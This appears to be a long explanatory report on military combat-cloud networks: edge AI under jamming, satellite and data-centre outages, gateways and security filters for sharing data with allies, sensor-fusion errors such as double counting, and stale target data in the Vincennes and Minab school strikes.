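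The last method is to let both posts carry on and reconcile their records afterwards. This works well for sightings, because software can combine the two lists and keep the time and source of each entry. It works badly for stocks. Each post has subtracted one interceptor from a stock of one, so the merged total is minus one. The merged record exposes the mistake, but too late to protect the people under the aircraft. Sorting events by time also requires accurate clocks, and many military radios set theirs by GPS, which the enemy may also be jamming.

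### AI without the data centre

AI models are similarly split between the centre and the edge. The largest ones need more memory than a vehicle can carry. A language model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 800 gigabytes if each parameter uses 16 bits. One with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Engineers can reduce this to about 4 by rounding every parameter to 4 bits, which usually makes the model less accurate. Models that only label objects in images can be smaller still, so a drone can carry one.

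Language models have a further problem at the edge, because a unit under jamming will often be missing data. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* reports that one of Anthropic's arguments against using its models in battle was that they may invent information when data is missing. By contrast, a model that labels vehicles in a video needs only the video, so it loses much less when the connection fails.

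In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander described the usual way to handle a lost link. The node keeps running the last model that somebody approved, stores its detections and data about its own condition, and sends them when the link returns. Hellander runs Scaleout, a Swedish company that supplies software for edge AI but not the radios, and he is describing his own product. The principle is still sound, because people have at least tested the approved model, whereas nobody would have checked a model that the node changed while out of contact.

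When the stored detections arrive, ten sightings of one tank over an afternoon can look like ten tanks. Watling suggests separate map layers for current and past detections, with a way to step back through time. He admits that technology can't fully solve this problem, so soldiers have to learn to be cautious when reading the map.

Nodes that update their models at different times will also disagree. Suppose the centre releases a new model that can tell an inflatable decoy from a real tank, and one vehicle receives it while another, under jamming, doesn't. If both then see the same decoy, the first will identify it correctly and the second will report a tank. Unless each detection is labelled with the model version that produced it, an analyst will take this for a disagreement between sensors. Keeping a small image with each detection would let the centre run the newer model on it later,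 but the image uses storage and bandwidth that the node may not have.

Scaleout's training method, federated learning, helps keep the models up to date. Each node trains on its own data and sends only the changes in its model to a collection point, which combines them. Hellander says that if one collection point fails, nodes can switch to another and training continues with the nodes still in reach. In describing this, he doesn't mention that the units under the heaviest jamming contribute least, although they are probably the ones seeing the enemy's newest equipment.

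### Outages in space and on the ground

Starlink failed across the entire Ukrainian front for about two and a half hours on the night of 24 July 2025. A fault in the software that runs the company's core network caused the outage, which affected users around the world. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025) quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who said that units flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another drone commander said his unit had postponed several operations. Brovdi's crews kept flying, though with much less information, so his account doesn't support the claim by Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews, that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". Militarnyi's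 *Global Starlink Outage* reports that a later failure again cut service along the whole front.

The US Navy had similar trouble in a test off California that August, when a global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting without communications for almost an hour, according to *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). No enemy was involved in either case. In Navy tests the previous April, controlling several boats and aircraft at once had required more data than Starlink could reliably carry. The Navy's report also faulted radios and network equipment from two other suppliers, so replacing Starlink alone wouldn't have fixed the tests.

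Having thousands of satellites protects Starlink against the loss of a few, but not against a fault in their shared software or the owner's decision to switch off service in an area. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, still thinks the trade-off is worthwhile, and told Jeans that users accept the weaknesses because the service is available almost everywhere. That is hard to dispute for Ukraine, which had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025. A sensible response is to keep using Starlink and also practise working without it.

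Damage on the ground lasted much longer. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host US bases. On 1 March, drones hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that banks and payment services were among those affected.

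Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building by dividing a region into availability zones, which are distinct data centres that act as backups for one another (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). The strikes defeated this plan by damaging several sites at once, and two of the three zones in the Emirates stopped working properly. According to AWS's March statement, in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, the third zone kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two. Such dependencies limit the protection a backup offers, and an operator may not discover them until the other sites fail.

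AWS customers in Bahrain had more warning. After the first zone suffered damage in March, AWS advised them to move to other regions. Most did so before a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. In September AWS said it could not restore Bahrain or one of the zones in the Emirates. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes AWS's explanation that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) reports that most customers of the lost zone in the Emirates had resumed work elsewhere from backups or data they could still copy. AWS could not recover data held only in the lost facilities.

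The effect on military operations is unknown. The US military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, and possibly other systems, but it did not disclose whether the attacks disrupted them, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website. Military planners can still learn from what happened to commercial customers. Those who had a copy in another region could carry on, whereas extra buildings within reach of the same drones gave much weaker protection. Ukraine's decision to allow Delta to run on servers abroad reflects the same principle. Reuters reports that the Emirates are now considering dispersed and underground sites for a large AI data-centre project.

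### How much to centralise

Central computing still has advantages despite these failures. Hellander, whose company sells the alternative, acknowledges that it gives everyone a consistent picture, offers far more computing power, and provides one place to approve models and enforce security rules. It also avoids much of the trouble with diverging copies. Colonel Jason Quinter, who led Project Dynamis, the US Marine Corps' contribution to CJADC2, said in 2024 that without the cloud the joint concept "just is not going to come to fruition".

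Watling shows that central control doesn't need a large fixed building. He wants one headquarters to combine sensor reports and direct scarce weapons, because it can compare more sources than a battalion. But he would put it in ten shipping containers with seven supporting vehicles, hidden somewhere such as a supermarket depot. Fibre-optic cable would connect it to transmitters some distance away, so that an enemy who traced the signals would find the masts rather than the staff. Palantir has begun deploying containers of Nvidia computing hardware for similar reasons, TechRadar reports. These containers are much harder to find than a data centre with a published address, although they hold far less computing power and need fuel, cooling and technicians close to the fighting.

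The Marines are looking at networks with no central server. In July 2026 the software company Ditto announced that Project Dynamis would evaluate its product, which lets devices share data directly over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or mesh radios, according to ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking* (2026). Eric Hanft of Ditto told Defense One that two nodes usually exchange data through a server, so they can't communicate when the server is out of reach, even if they are side by side. Direct sharing removes the dependence on a server, but the problem of the last interceptor remains because each device works from its own copy of the record.

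Evaluating a system doesn't commit the Marines to adopting it, and they haven't given up on the cloud. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Project Dynamis* lists among its aims both a common store of data for the joint force, which it calls a "data fabric", and a decentralised mesh. Combining the two is more sensible than relying on either alone. Distant data centres can train models, hold archives and support planning, with copies far enough apart that one campaign of strikes can't reach them all. A unit's own computers should hold what it needs for the next several hours, including maps, orders, a tested model and its weapons allocation. Holding more would be expensive, because every extra node is another machine to power, update and keep out of enemy hands.

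The Marine Corps' technical support unit for tactical systems, MCTSSA, trained Marines on four proof-of-concept network kits for a summer exercise meant to guide later purchases. Marine Corps documents describe tests under "degraded or denied" communications, but Defense One found it hard to establish whether any of these tests had cut off access to the cloud. Disconnecting the cloud for two days in the middle of an exercise would show which jobs stop and which ones people can still do with the equipment on their vehicles.

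## Gateways: passing data between formats, secrecy levels and allies

A report can cross every radio link intact and still be useless if the receiving computer cannot read its format or the rules forbid the recipient to see it. People call the equipment that handles either problem a gateway, although the problems have little in common. Translating between formats is an engineering problem, whereas officials set the policy on who may receive a report and software enforces it.

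Products often combine format translation with access control. Osborn (2026), drawing on the manufacturer's own description, describes HUNTR, a gateway from the American company Curtiss-Wright that translates between six formats and controls access according to each user's role. Using one piece of software for both jobs saves weight and power in a vehicle, but it makes faults harder to trace. If an ally receives only a rough position for a target, the message format may have had no room for a better one, which an engineer can fix. Alternatively, an official may have decided that the ally shouldn't learn how good the sensor is, and only the official can change that decision.

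### What translation can change

Suppose an F-22's sensor detects another aircraft and measures its direction well but its distance badly. The fighter's computer records the position as an ellipse that extends 1,000 metres either way along the line of sight and 100 metres to each side. The F-22 shares this with other F-22s over their own link, and a gateway converts the track into a Link 16 message for everyone else. Link 16 reduces the accuracy of an air track to a quality score from 0 to 15, so the message leaves out the ellipse's shape. When another gateway copies the message into the combat cloud, it may turn the score into a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres. A pilot looking for the aircraft would then have ten times the area to search.

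A copy can also look more precise than the original. If the cloud stores positions in degrees to seven decimal places, the last digit represents about a centimetre. An officer reading that number cannot tell that the sensor's measurement could be off by a kilometre unless the software keeps and displays the margin of error.

A drone's report can change in other ways. Suppose software on the drone labels a vehicle as a tank with a confidence score of 0.62 and gives a position accurate to within 30 metres.

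| Part of the report | What a careless gateway does | What the next user may believe |
|---|---|---|
| Position, to within 30 metres | Drops the margin of error | The coordinates are exact |
| Confidence of 0.62 | Leaves it out, because the new format has no field for it | The software was certain |
| Time of the sighting | Substitutes the time of arrival | The vehicle is there now |
| Source: one drone's camera | Substitutes the gateway's own name | A second observer has seen it |
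| Type: tank; identity: unknown | Enters "hostile" | Somebody has checked whose tank it is |

A report might wait 40 seconds in a queue, during which a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second covers 600 metres, so a wrong timestamp can send shells to a place the vehicle has already left. Losing the source matters most when software later fuses the reports, because one sighting that arrives by two routes can be counted as two. Changing "tank" to "hostile" is the most dangerous change, because the image shows only a type of vehicle, and Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72.

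Even a careful conversion of identity codes can change their meaning. Link 16 has seven identities, including "suspect" and "assumed friend". An ally whose system has only "friend", "unknown" and "hostile" must relabel a suspect track as either "hostile", which overstates the evidence, or "unknown", which loses the warning.

The best protection is to store the original message alongside the translation so that analysts can check it. A radio link may not have room for both, but the gateway can send the shorter translation at once and the original when a better connection is available. Designers should also leave missing values empty, because software that replaces a missing altitude with zero can make an airborne aircraft appear to be on the ground.

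Gateways increasingly carry orders as well as reports. The latest HUNTR handles MAVLink, a protocol that many small drones use, and Curtiss-Wright says this lets a command system send missions directly to them. A translation error can therefore misdirect an aircraft. One system may measure height from sea level and another from the take-off point. If the gateway doesn't convert between the two, a drone that took off from a hill 200 metres above sea level and was ordered to fly at 300 metres could fly 200 metres too high or too low. At Timber Express, an exercise led by the German air force, HUNTR passed data between networks using several formats, including Link 16 and its NATO relative Link 22. Osborn reports which networks it connected but gives no figures for how accurately it translated the data.

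### Forty-five translators or ten

Connecting *n* formats takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 translators if engineers build one for each pair, but only *n* if each format has one translator to and from a shared format. Ten formats would need 45 translators with the pairwise method and 10 with the shared format. An eleventh would add ten translators in the first case but only one in the second, and changing an existing format would cause a similar difference in work.

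The shared format has drawbacks. Each message is translated twice instead of once, and any information the shared format can't represent is lost to everyone. A badly defined field also gives every user wrong information at once, whereas a faulty pairwise translator affects only the two systems it connects. Still, with ten formats to connect, needing fewer translators is a strong reason to use a shared format, and the US Army's common data layer is based on the same reasoning.

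Somebody then has to check that each connection works. The Pentagon has struggled with this in Advana, a data repository that serves management more than combat and draws on 437 systems. According to MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues*, auditors found that the office in charge had connected 78 of 387 source systems without a data-sharing agreement. It also lacked proper checks that incoming data was complete and accurate, and didn't tell the owners of source systems when an interface failed. The auditors concluded that the office had only "limited assurance" about the data. The office declined to accept ten of their twelve recommendations, and plans to keep agreements only for unusual cases. A combat cloud might manage without some of the paperwork, but it needs error notices because the owner of the source system is often the only person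 who can correct the fault.

### Checking what may leave

Now suppose the drone's report has to leave a secret American network for one that allies share. It must pass through a cross-domain solution, a controlled device that inspects and filters data between networks of different classification. Designs vary, but the device typically works through these steps:

1. It authenticates the sending system by checking a digital certificate, and refuses messages from strangers.
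2. It checks the structure, meaning that every field has the right length and stands in the right place. Attackers often use malformed messages to crash or take over the software that reads them.
3. It inspects the content. A latitude must lie between −90 and 90 degrees, an identity must come from the approved list, and a field for remarks may have to be empty.
4. It reads the secrecy label and compares it with the rules for the receiving network.
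5. It releases the message or blocks it, or sends a doubtful case to a person. It may also remove a forbidden field or round a position before release.
6. It logs the decision, so that investigators can later find out what left and when.

Some connections must carry data in only one direction, which a data diode guarantees physically. It uses an optical fibre with only a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end, so nothing can travel back whatever software an intruder installs. A headquarters can use one to bring public weather data into a secret network without opening a path for secrets to leave. The receiver can't confirm that a message arrived, so the sender has to repeat it or add extra data that helps the receiver repair errors. A diode also doesn't inspect the data, so a malicious file can still get in.

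These devices take a long time to build and approve. Defense One (2024) quoted an official preparing for a multinational naval exercise who said the military did not have "a year and a half" to build a new cross-domain solution to connect a country that "wasn't a partner yesterday." Format changes also cause delays, though smaller ones. If the Army adds a field recording which version of an AI model made each detection, a strict filter will strip out the field or block the message until someone writes a rule for it.

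### Labels that software can read

A filter can apply a rule about secrecy only if the data carries a label the filter can read. NATO's standard STANAG 4774 sets out the format for these labels, which name the security policy that applies, the level of classification and any further limits, such as which countries may receive the data. A companion standard, STANAG 4778, sets out how to bind the label to the data so that the two stay together as files move between systems. A digital signature can then show whether anyone has altered the label or the data, but not whether the author chose the right label.

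Once data is labelled, software can decide access from the attributes of the user and the data. A rule might open a report only to people whose clearance is high enough, whose country is listed on the label, and who work on the relevant operation. Traditional security guards the edge of the network, so a person inside can often see most of what it holds. The newer approach, which the Pentagon calls data-centric security, protects each item separately and relies on zero trust, the practice of checking every request. This appeals to coalitions because they could admit a new partner by changing some rules instead of building another network.

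Encryption can enforce the decision. ACP 240, an allied military standard, supports encrypting individual items and attaching permissions to them. But if a unit's software has to fetch the key from a distant server, jamming can stop the unit from opening the file. Storing keys on the unit's own computer avoids this but makes it harder to withdraw access from a partner who leaves the coalition or a vehicle that the enemy captures.

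All of this depends on the person who writes the label, who has good reasons to be too strict. Nobody gets into trouble for marking a harmless report "NOFORN", the American marking that forbids release to foreigners. Colonel Jared Voneida commanded the Pacific branch of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks. According to DISA, he said Indo-Pacific Command had asked his staff to stop using the marking by habit because "we're killing ourselves and our releasability with our allies and partners".

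People can also bypass the gateway. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the messaging app Signal on his own phone to send details of American air strikes two to four hours before they took place. The DoD Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that this risked compromising sensitive information. It recommended only that US Central Command review its classification procedures and ensure that staff mark each portion of a document properly. Better marking is worthwhile, but it would not prevent someone from typing secret information into a personal phone.

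### Free text, pictures and summaries

Filters work best on fixed-format messages, because every field has a known meaning and a limited set of values. Free text has no such fields, so a filter can search for a code name or the word "secret" but will probably miss a sentence such as "our friend in the ministry expects the convoy on Tuesday", which reveals a source in the ministry. It may also block a harmless report that contains a forbidden word.

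Pictures are harder still. Software can strip the location data from an image file and re-encode the pixels, which destroys many kinds of hidden message. It is much less able to judge whether the picture's sharpness reveals how good the camera is, or whether a ridge in the background reveals where the drone was flying.

AI-generated summaries are hard to label because they mix facts from documents with different labels. The cautious rule is to give each summary the strictest label among its sources. Suppose one report in twenty is closed to foreigners, and a summary draws on 20 reports picked at random. The chance that at least one is restricted is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so the rule would keep most such summaries from allies. Staff could instead label the summary by its content, but they would have to notice every trace of a restricted source, which is hard in fluent text.

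A safer method is to give the AI model only the documents that a particular ally may read and have it write a separate summary for that ally, so that it can't leak the documents it never received. However, the American and allied summaries may then lead to different conclusions. If a restricted report casts doubt on the others, the ally gets a more confident summary than the full evidence supports.

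Harmless items can also add up to a secret. One message may mention a fuel delivery, another a request for tanker aircraft and a third some cancelled leave, and together they may reveal the night of an attack. In 2018 journalists and researchers noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases, although each soldier had recorded only a run. A filter that checks messages one at a time can't catch this. It would need a record of everything the recipient has already received, and that record still wouldn't include what the recipient has learned elsewhere. A combat cloud makes the problem worse because its purpose is to put scattered facts in one place.

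### Separate networks for separate allies

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (July 2025) examined the Pentagon's progress in sharing data under CJADC2. The goal was for every approved partner to be able to see and act on data from every other partner's command system, but American commands were still sharing secret information through many separate networks, often with one partner on each. The evaluators credited the Pentagon with progress towards data-centric security but said that the technology was advancing faster than the policy for it.

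The chosen replacement was the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE), which the Air Force was developing for chat, email, files, voice and video. The Air Force had not clearly defined when SABRE would be ready. Programme staff said that, as software, it would probably never have a clear finishing point, so the evaluators had no standard to judge it by. They watched SABRE at a coalition demonstration in 2024 and couldn't determine how far it would meet the goal.

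They also found that the Pentagon had no common method for judging the security of data-centric networks, so commanders were building them to different criteria. The more basic gap was that it had no standard for labelling data on networks shared with allies. If two commands write "releasable to Japan" in different ways, software can't apply one rule to both. The plan to share secrets through such networks might also not comply with existing policy on foreign partners.

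The Pentagon agreed to all three of the Inspector General's recommendations. It approved a common assessment method in March 2025, before the report came out, and promised to review it after six months. The recommendations to define a first usable version of SABRE and to set labelling standards were still open at publication.

DISA has since taken over this work from the Air Force, completing the transfer on 1 October. In June 2026 it presented a plan for a Coalition Information Environment, which would connect existing networks instead of creating a new one for each operation, according to ExecutiveGov's *DISA to Develop Coalition Data-Sharing Capability Under New MPE Strategy* (2026). DISA aims to fold SABRE and other coalition networks into the new environment. MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares for MPE Rollout in Pacific, European Theaters* reports that the agency plans a first usable release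 in early 2027, beginning in the Pacific. DISA has demonstrated near-real-time sharing with allies who used their own equipment. This is encouraging, but the Inspector General's question about what counts as ready now applies to a larger system.

Indo-Pacific Command's own network seems further along. Brigadier General Michael Smith, who directs the command's communications, said that 2026 was the first year in which partners worked together on it with a common operating picture, though he acknowledged that some of the older two-country networks were still running (UA.News, *US Command Reports Common Operational Picture with Partners*, 2026). He has also complained that across the American services "everyone does their own thing" on partner networks (GovCIO Media, *INDOPACOM Tasks Industry with Addressing IT Challenges in Theater*). A regional network can serve its users well and still become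 one more system for DISA to connect. Miyi Chung, the technical director of DISA's Pacific branch, similarly warned Breaking Defense (2025) that CJADC2 "was never meant to be a silo for each theater".

### Software that helps decide what to release

Even on a shared network, someone has to decide whether each report may go to a given ally. In the American system, trained foreign disclosure officers do this by comparing the report with the policy for that country. They may ask the author for a version that leaves out the source. The work is slow, and a target may have moved before they finish.

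Maven includes a tool called Machine-Assisted Disclosure to speed up disclosure to allies. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites unpublished Palantir documents and describes a portal that tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. The portal's policy library uses a large language model. CSIS reasonably expects that automating even part of the process could get intelligence to allies much sooner. It gives no error rates and doesn't say whether an officer approves each product before the software sends it. Officer approval matters because a tool that applies disclosure rules itself carries much more risk than one that finds the relevant rule for an officer.

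Such a tool can release too much or withhold what a partner needs. Suppose it handles 1,000 reports a day, 50 of which contain something the ally must not see. It stops 49 of those 50, but also stops 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Officers then read 144 held reports instead of 1,000, and can release the 95 harmless ones after a delay. The remaining sensitive report is among the 856 sent automatically, without human review. If officers also checked 50 of those at random each day, they would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and by then the ally would already have it.

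Officials can make the tool stricter, but it will then hold back more reports that are safe to share. A leak may expose an agent and can't be undone, but withholding a report can kill people too, for instance when a ship's crew never hears about a missile battery on the coast ahead. Mistaken withholding is also easier to overlook, because an ally can't complain about a report it doesn't know exists. The setting should therefore depend on the kind of report. Fixed-format warnings of missiles and aircraft can go out automatically under rules the allies have agreed in advance, because these warnings reveal little and lose their value within minutes. Reports from agents and intercepted conversations should wait for an officer, even if the software has already drafted the version for release.

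## The shared picture: how reports are combined and errors spread

Once a report has passed the gateways, software has to work out what it adds to the reports already there. Three reports of a truck may mean three trucks, one truck that three sensors detected, or one sighting that arrived three times. The common operating picture shows the result, usually as a single symbol on a map, and most users never see the original reports.

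### How a track forms

Suppose a ground radar and a drone are both watching a truck on a road. The radar measures a distance and a direction from its own position, while the drone gives a point on the map. Tracking software first converts both to the same coordinates, which requires the exact position of each sensor and the direction it faces. If the radar's heading is wrong by one degree, an object 50 kilometres away appears about 870 metres to one side, and the map may show one truck as two.

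Times have to match as well. If the last report, from ten seconds ago, showed the truck heading east at 15 metres a second, the software moves the track 150 metres east before comparing it with a new report.

The software then decides whether a new report concerns the same truck. Suppose it predicts that the truck is now 1,000 metres east of a crossroads, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 100 metres. The drone reports a truck 1,150 metres east, with a typical error of 50 metres. If the two errors are independent, the predicted and reported positions should typically differ by √(100² + 50²), or about 112 metres. The actual gap of 150 metres is not unusual, so the software assigns the report to the existing track. A gap of 1,000 metres would be about nine times the typical one, and the software would start a new track.

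Matching reports to tracks is much harder in traffic. If trucks are driving 50 metres apart, one report may fit several tracks. Simple programs choose the nearest track. More sophisticated ones keep several explanations and drop those that later reports contradict, which takes more computing power and may leave the user without a firm answer for a while. A wrong choice can merge two vehicles into one track, so that a real vehicle disappears from the map, or split one vehicle into two tracks.

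After matching the report to a track, the software updates the position by taking a weighted average. Each estimate counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the square of its typical error:

*x* = (*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two estimates of the position, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. The drone's report is twice as accurate as the prediction, so it gets four times the weight. The new estimate is 1,120 metres east of the crossroads, with an error of about 45 metres. This averaging is the core of the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and much tracking software still uses in some form. The combined estimate is better than either original estimate, but only if their errors are independent.

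Identifying an object requires other evidence. An aircraft may carry a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer proves little because the transponder may be broken. Software can also infer identity from an object's speed and route or from an AI model's label, and a person can enter an identity by hand. The identity then stays with the track as the object moves. If a bus passes an enemy truck at a junction and the software confuses the two, the truck's "hostile" label may be transferred to the bus.

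### USS Vincennes and the two track numbers

Crews refer to tracks by number, so they can also look up the wrong aircraft. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

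Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official US investigation, which compared the crew's statements with the ship's data tapes. Vincennes had first given the airliner the track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had given it 4131. The ships shared tracks over a data link, and the system correctly matched both numbers to one aircraft and kept 4131. Anyone on Vincennes who still had 4474 in mind now had the wrong number.

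The crew also misidentified the aircraft. An operator challenged it by IFF and received a code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators concluded that he had probably left his equipment pointing at the airport while the airliner flew away from it, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The tapes show that the airliner sent only a civilian code.

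In the last minutes, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The tapes show that it was climbing steadily and had reached about 12,000 feet. Fogarty's report attributed much of this error to stress and to people unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. Later accounts add a mechanical explanation: the network had reused the aircraft's old number, 4474, for an American attack aircraft far away that was descending. Someone who entered that number would have read accurate data about the wrong plane. Both explanations may be true. The mechanical fault would at least be easy to prevent by not reusing a number while people may still be saying it aloud.

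### One report counted three times

Suppose that a vehicle is as likely to be hostile as not, and that software on a drone reports it as hostile. The software gives that label to 70 per cent of hostile vehicles and, by mistake, to 30 per cent of the others. The odds that the vehicle is hostile start at 1 to 1, and the report multiplies them by 70/30. They become 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70 per cent.

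The drone's unit sends the report straight to the combat cloud. An allied liaison officer copies it into another network, which also feeds the cloud, and an intelligence cell includes it in an hourly summary. The cloud now has three reports from three senders. If the fusion software treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 7/3 three times:

(7/3)³ = 343/27 ≈ 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 equal a probability of about 93 per cent, although nobody has looked at the vehicle again. Three independent sightings of the same quality would justify that figure, but the map does not show whether it came from three sightings or one.

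The error can grow if the result travels in a circle, which engineers call "data incest". The cloud might send its 93 per cent back to the drone's unit as a higher headquarters' assessment, and the unit might enter it as a new report. The cloud would then multiply 12.7 by itself, giving odds of about 161 to 1, or 99.4 per cent.

The same error affects position estimates. If a radar locates a target to within 100 metres and the software counts that report three times, it will report an accuracy of 58 metres. An officer might then choose a smaller warhead, or fire fewer shells, because the position seems more accurate than it is.

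Different sensors can also make the same mistake. Two drones that run the same AI model may both mistake a tractor for a tank, because the model on each drone was trained on the same pictures. The drones see the tractor from different angles, so their two reports are stronger evidence than one sighting. They are weaker evidence than two independent sightings, though it is hard to say how much weaker.

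### Recording the source, and averaging with care

The most direct way to prevent double counting is to record where each report came from. The original sensor gives the report a unique identifier, and every later copy, translation or summary has to keep it. Before counting a report, the fusion software checks whether it has already counted one with the same identifier. Link 16 has a simpler rule for positions, under which only the unit with the best data on a track reports it. This prevents most double counting but discards the other units' measurements.

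People and gateways tend to lose the record of a report's origin when they rewrite a message. An officer who types "armour reported near the wood" into a summary probably won't copy the identifier from the drone's report. An estimate that draws on hundreds of reports also needs hundreds of identifiers, which take up bandwidth on a weak link.

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a method for such cases in 1997, in *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations*. They called it covariance intersection. It combines two estimates safely when nobody knows how much evidence they share. A covariance is a table of numbers that describes how large an estimate's errors are in each direction and how they relate, and on a map it can be drawn as an ellipse. If *a* and *b* are the two estimated positions and *A* and *B* are their covariances, the combined position *x*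 and its covariance *P* are:

*P*⁻¹ = ω*A*⁻¹ + (1 − ω)*B*⁻¹

*x* = *P*[ω*A*⁻¹*a* + (1 − ω)*B*⁻¹*b*]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses the value that makes *P* smallest. The ordinary method for independent estimates gives each a full weight of 1. Here the weights add up to 1, so if *b* is a copy of *a*, the result equals *a*, with the same covariance, whatever the value of ω. Julier and Uhlmann proved more generally that if neither estimate understates its own error, the combined estimate won't either, however closely the two are related.

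Covariance intersection loses precision when the estimates really are independent. In the earlier example, the F-22's measurement was uncertain by 1,000 metres along its line of sight and 100 metres across it. If a second, equally accurate fighter views the same target at right angles to the F-22's line of sight, the ordinary method fixes the target to within about 100 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection gives about 141 metres, which doubles the area to search. If both fighters were looking from the same direction with equal accuracy, covariance intersection would gain nothing from the second measurement.

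Software can combine identity reports in a similar way, by averaging their evidence instead of adding it up. If three copies of a report give an identity a 70 per cent probability, the combined probability stays at 70 per cent. It also stays at 70 per cent if the three reports are independent, although it should then rise to 93 per cent.

Using covariance intersection everywhere would therefore waste much of the benefit of having many sensors. The ordinary method makes more sense for sensors whose errors engineers have tested and found independent, and covariance intersection for estimates that arrive from other networks without a history. Neither method helps when a report is wrong but its stated uncertainty is low.

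### Moving objects and fixed sites

A late report of a moving vehicle can still be useful. If the report is 40 seconds old, a vehicle driving at 15 metres a second has moved 600 metres since the sighting. Software can correct for most of that distance if it has the true time of the sighting and the vehicle's speed and direction. If the speed is known to within 2 metres a second and the vehicle stays on the road, the prediction is off by at most 80 metres. If the vehicle might have turned, it could be anywhere within 600 metres, an area of about 1.1 square kilometres. After ten minutes at the same speed, the area is about 250 square kilometres. Good tracking software widens the ellipse of possible positions as time passes and eventually drops the track.

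A building's coordinates can stay correct for decades while the description beside them goes out of date, for example when a barracks becomes a clinic. Tracking software uses an object's speed to calculate how much its uncertainty ellipse should grow between reports. A building doesn't move, so its ellipse stays the same size even when the description is out of date.

An intelligence service could still estimate how often sites change use. If one site in a hundred did so each year, about 68 of every 1,000 would have changed after seven years without a check. Most of those 68 might still be military in some way, but nobody could tell which ones without looking again.

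Rechecking old target data takes a lot of work. Former officials say in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that in the mid-2010s some American targeting data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update several thousand targets there, and updating the critical ones took more than a year.

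### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International study of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted structures, a football field and markings for children's activities, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Guard's navy still used other buildings on the same block, as Just Security notes. An old entry describing the whole compound as naval would still have been partly true, which may have made the error harder to spot.

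In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool, according to people familiar with the inquiry who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering data by hand. GAO reported in 2020 that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs", and its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two systems that analysts use to comment on images have historically not been connected to MIDB. The military also keeps its no-strike lists in MIDB, so a single correction might have moved the school from the target list to a no-strike list.

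The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. Age alone is a poor explanation, because commercial images already showed a playground in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the picture in the file was older than that, or it showed the changes and nobody questioned what the building was for.

According to The New Indian Express, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. If all five groups relied on the same database entry, however, they were counting one report five times, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. Later reviewers may also have been reassured by the earlier approvals.

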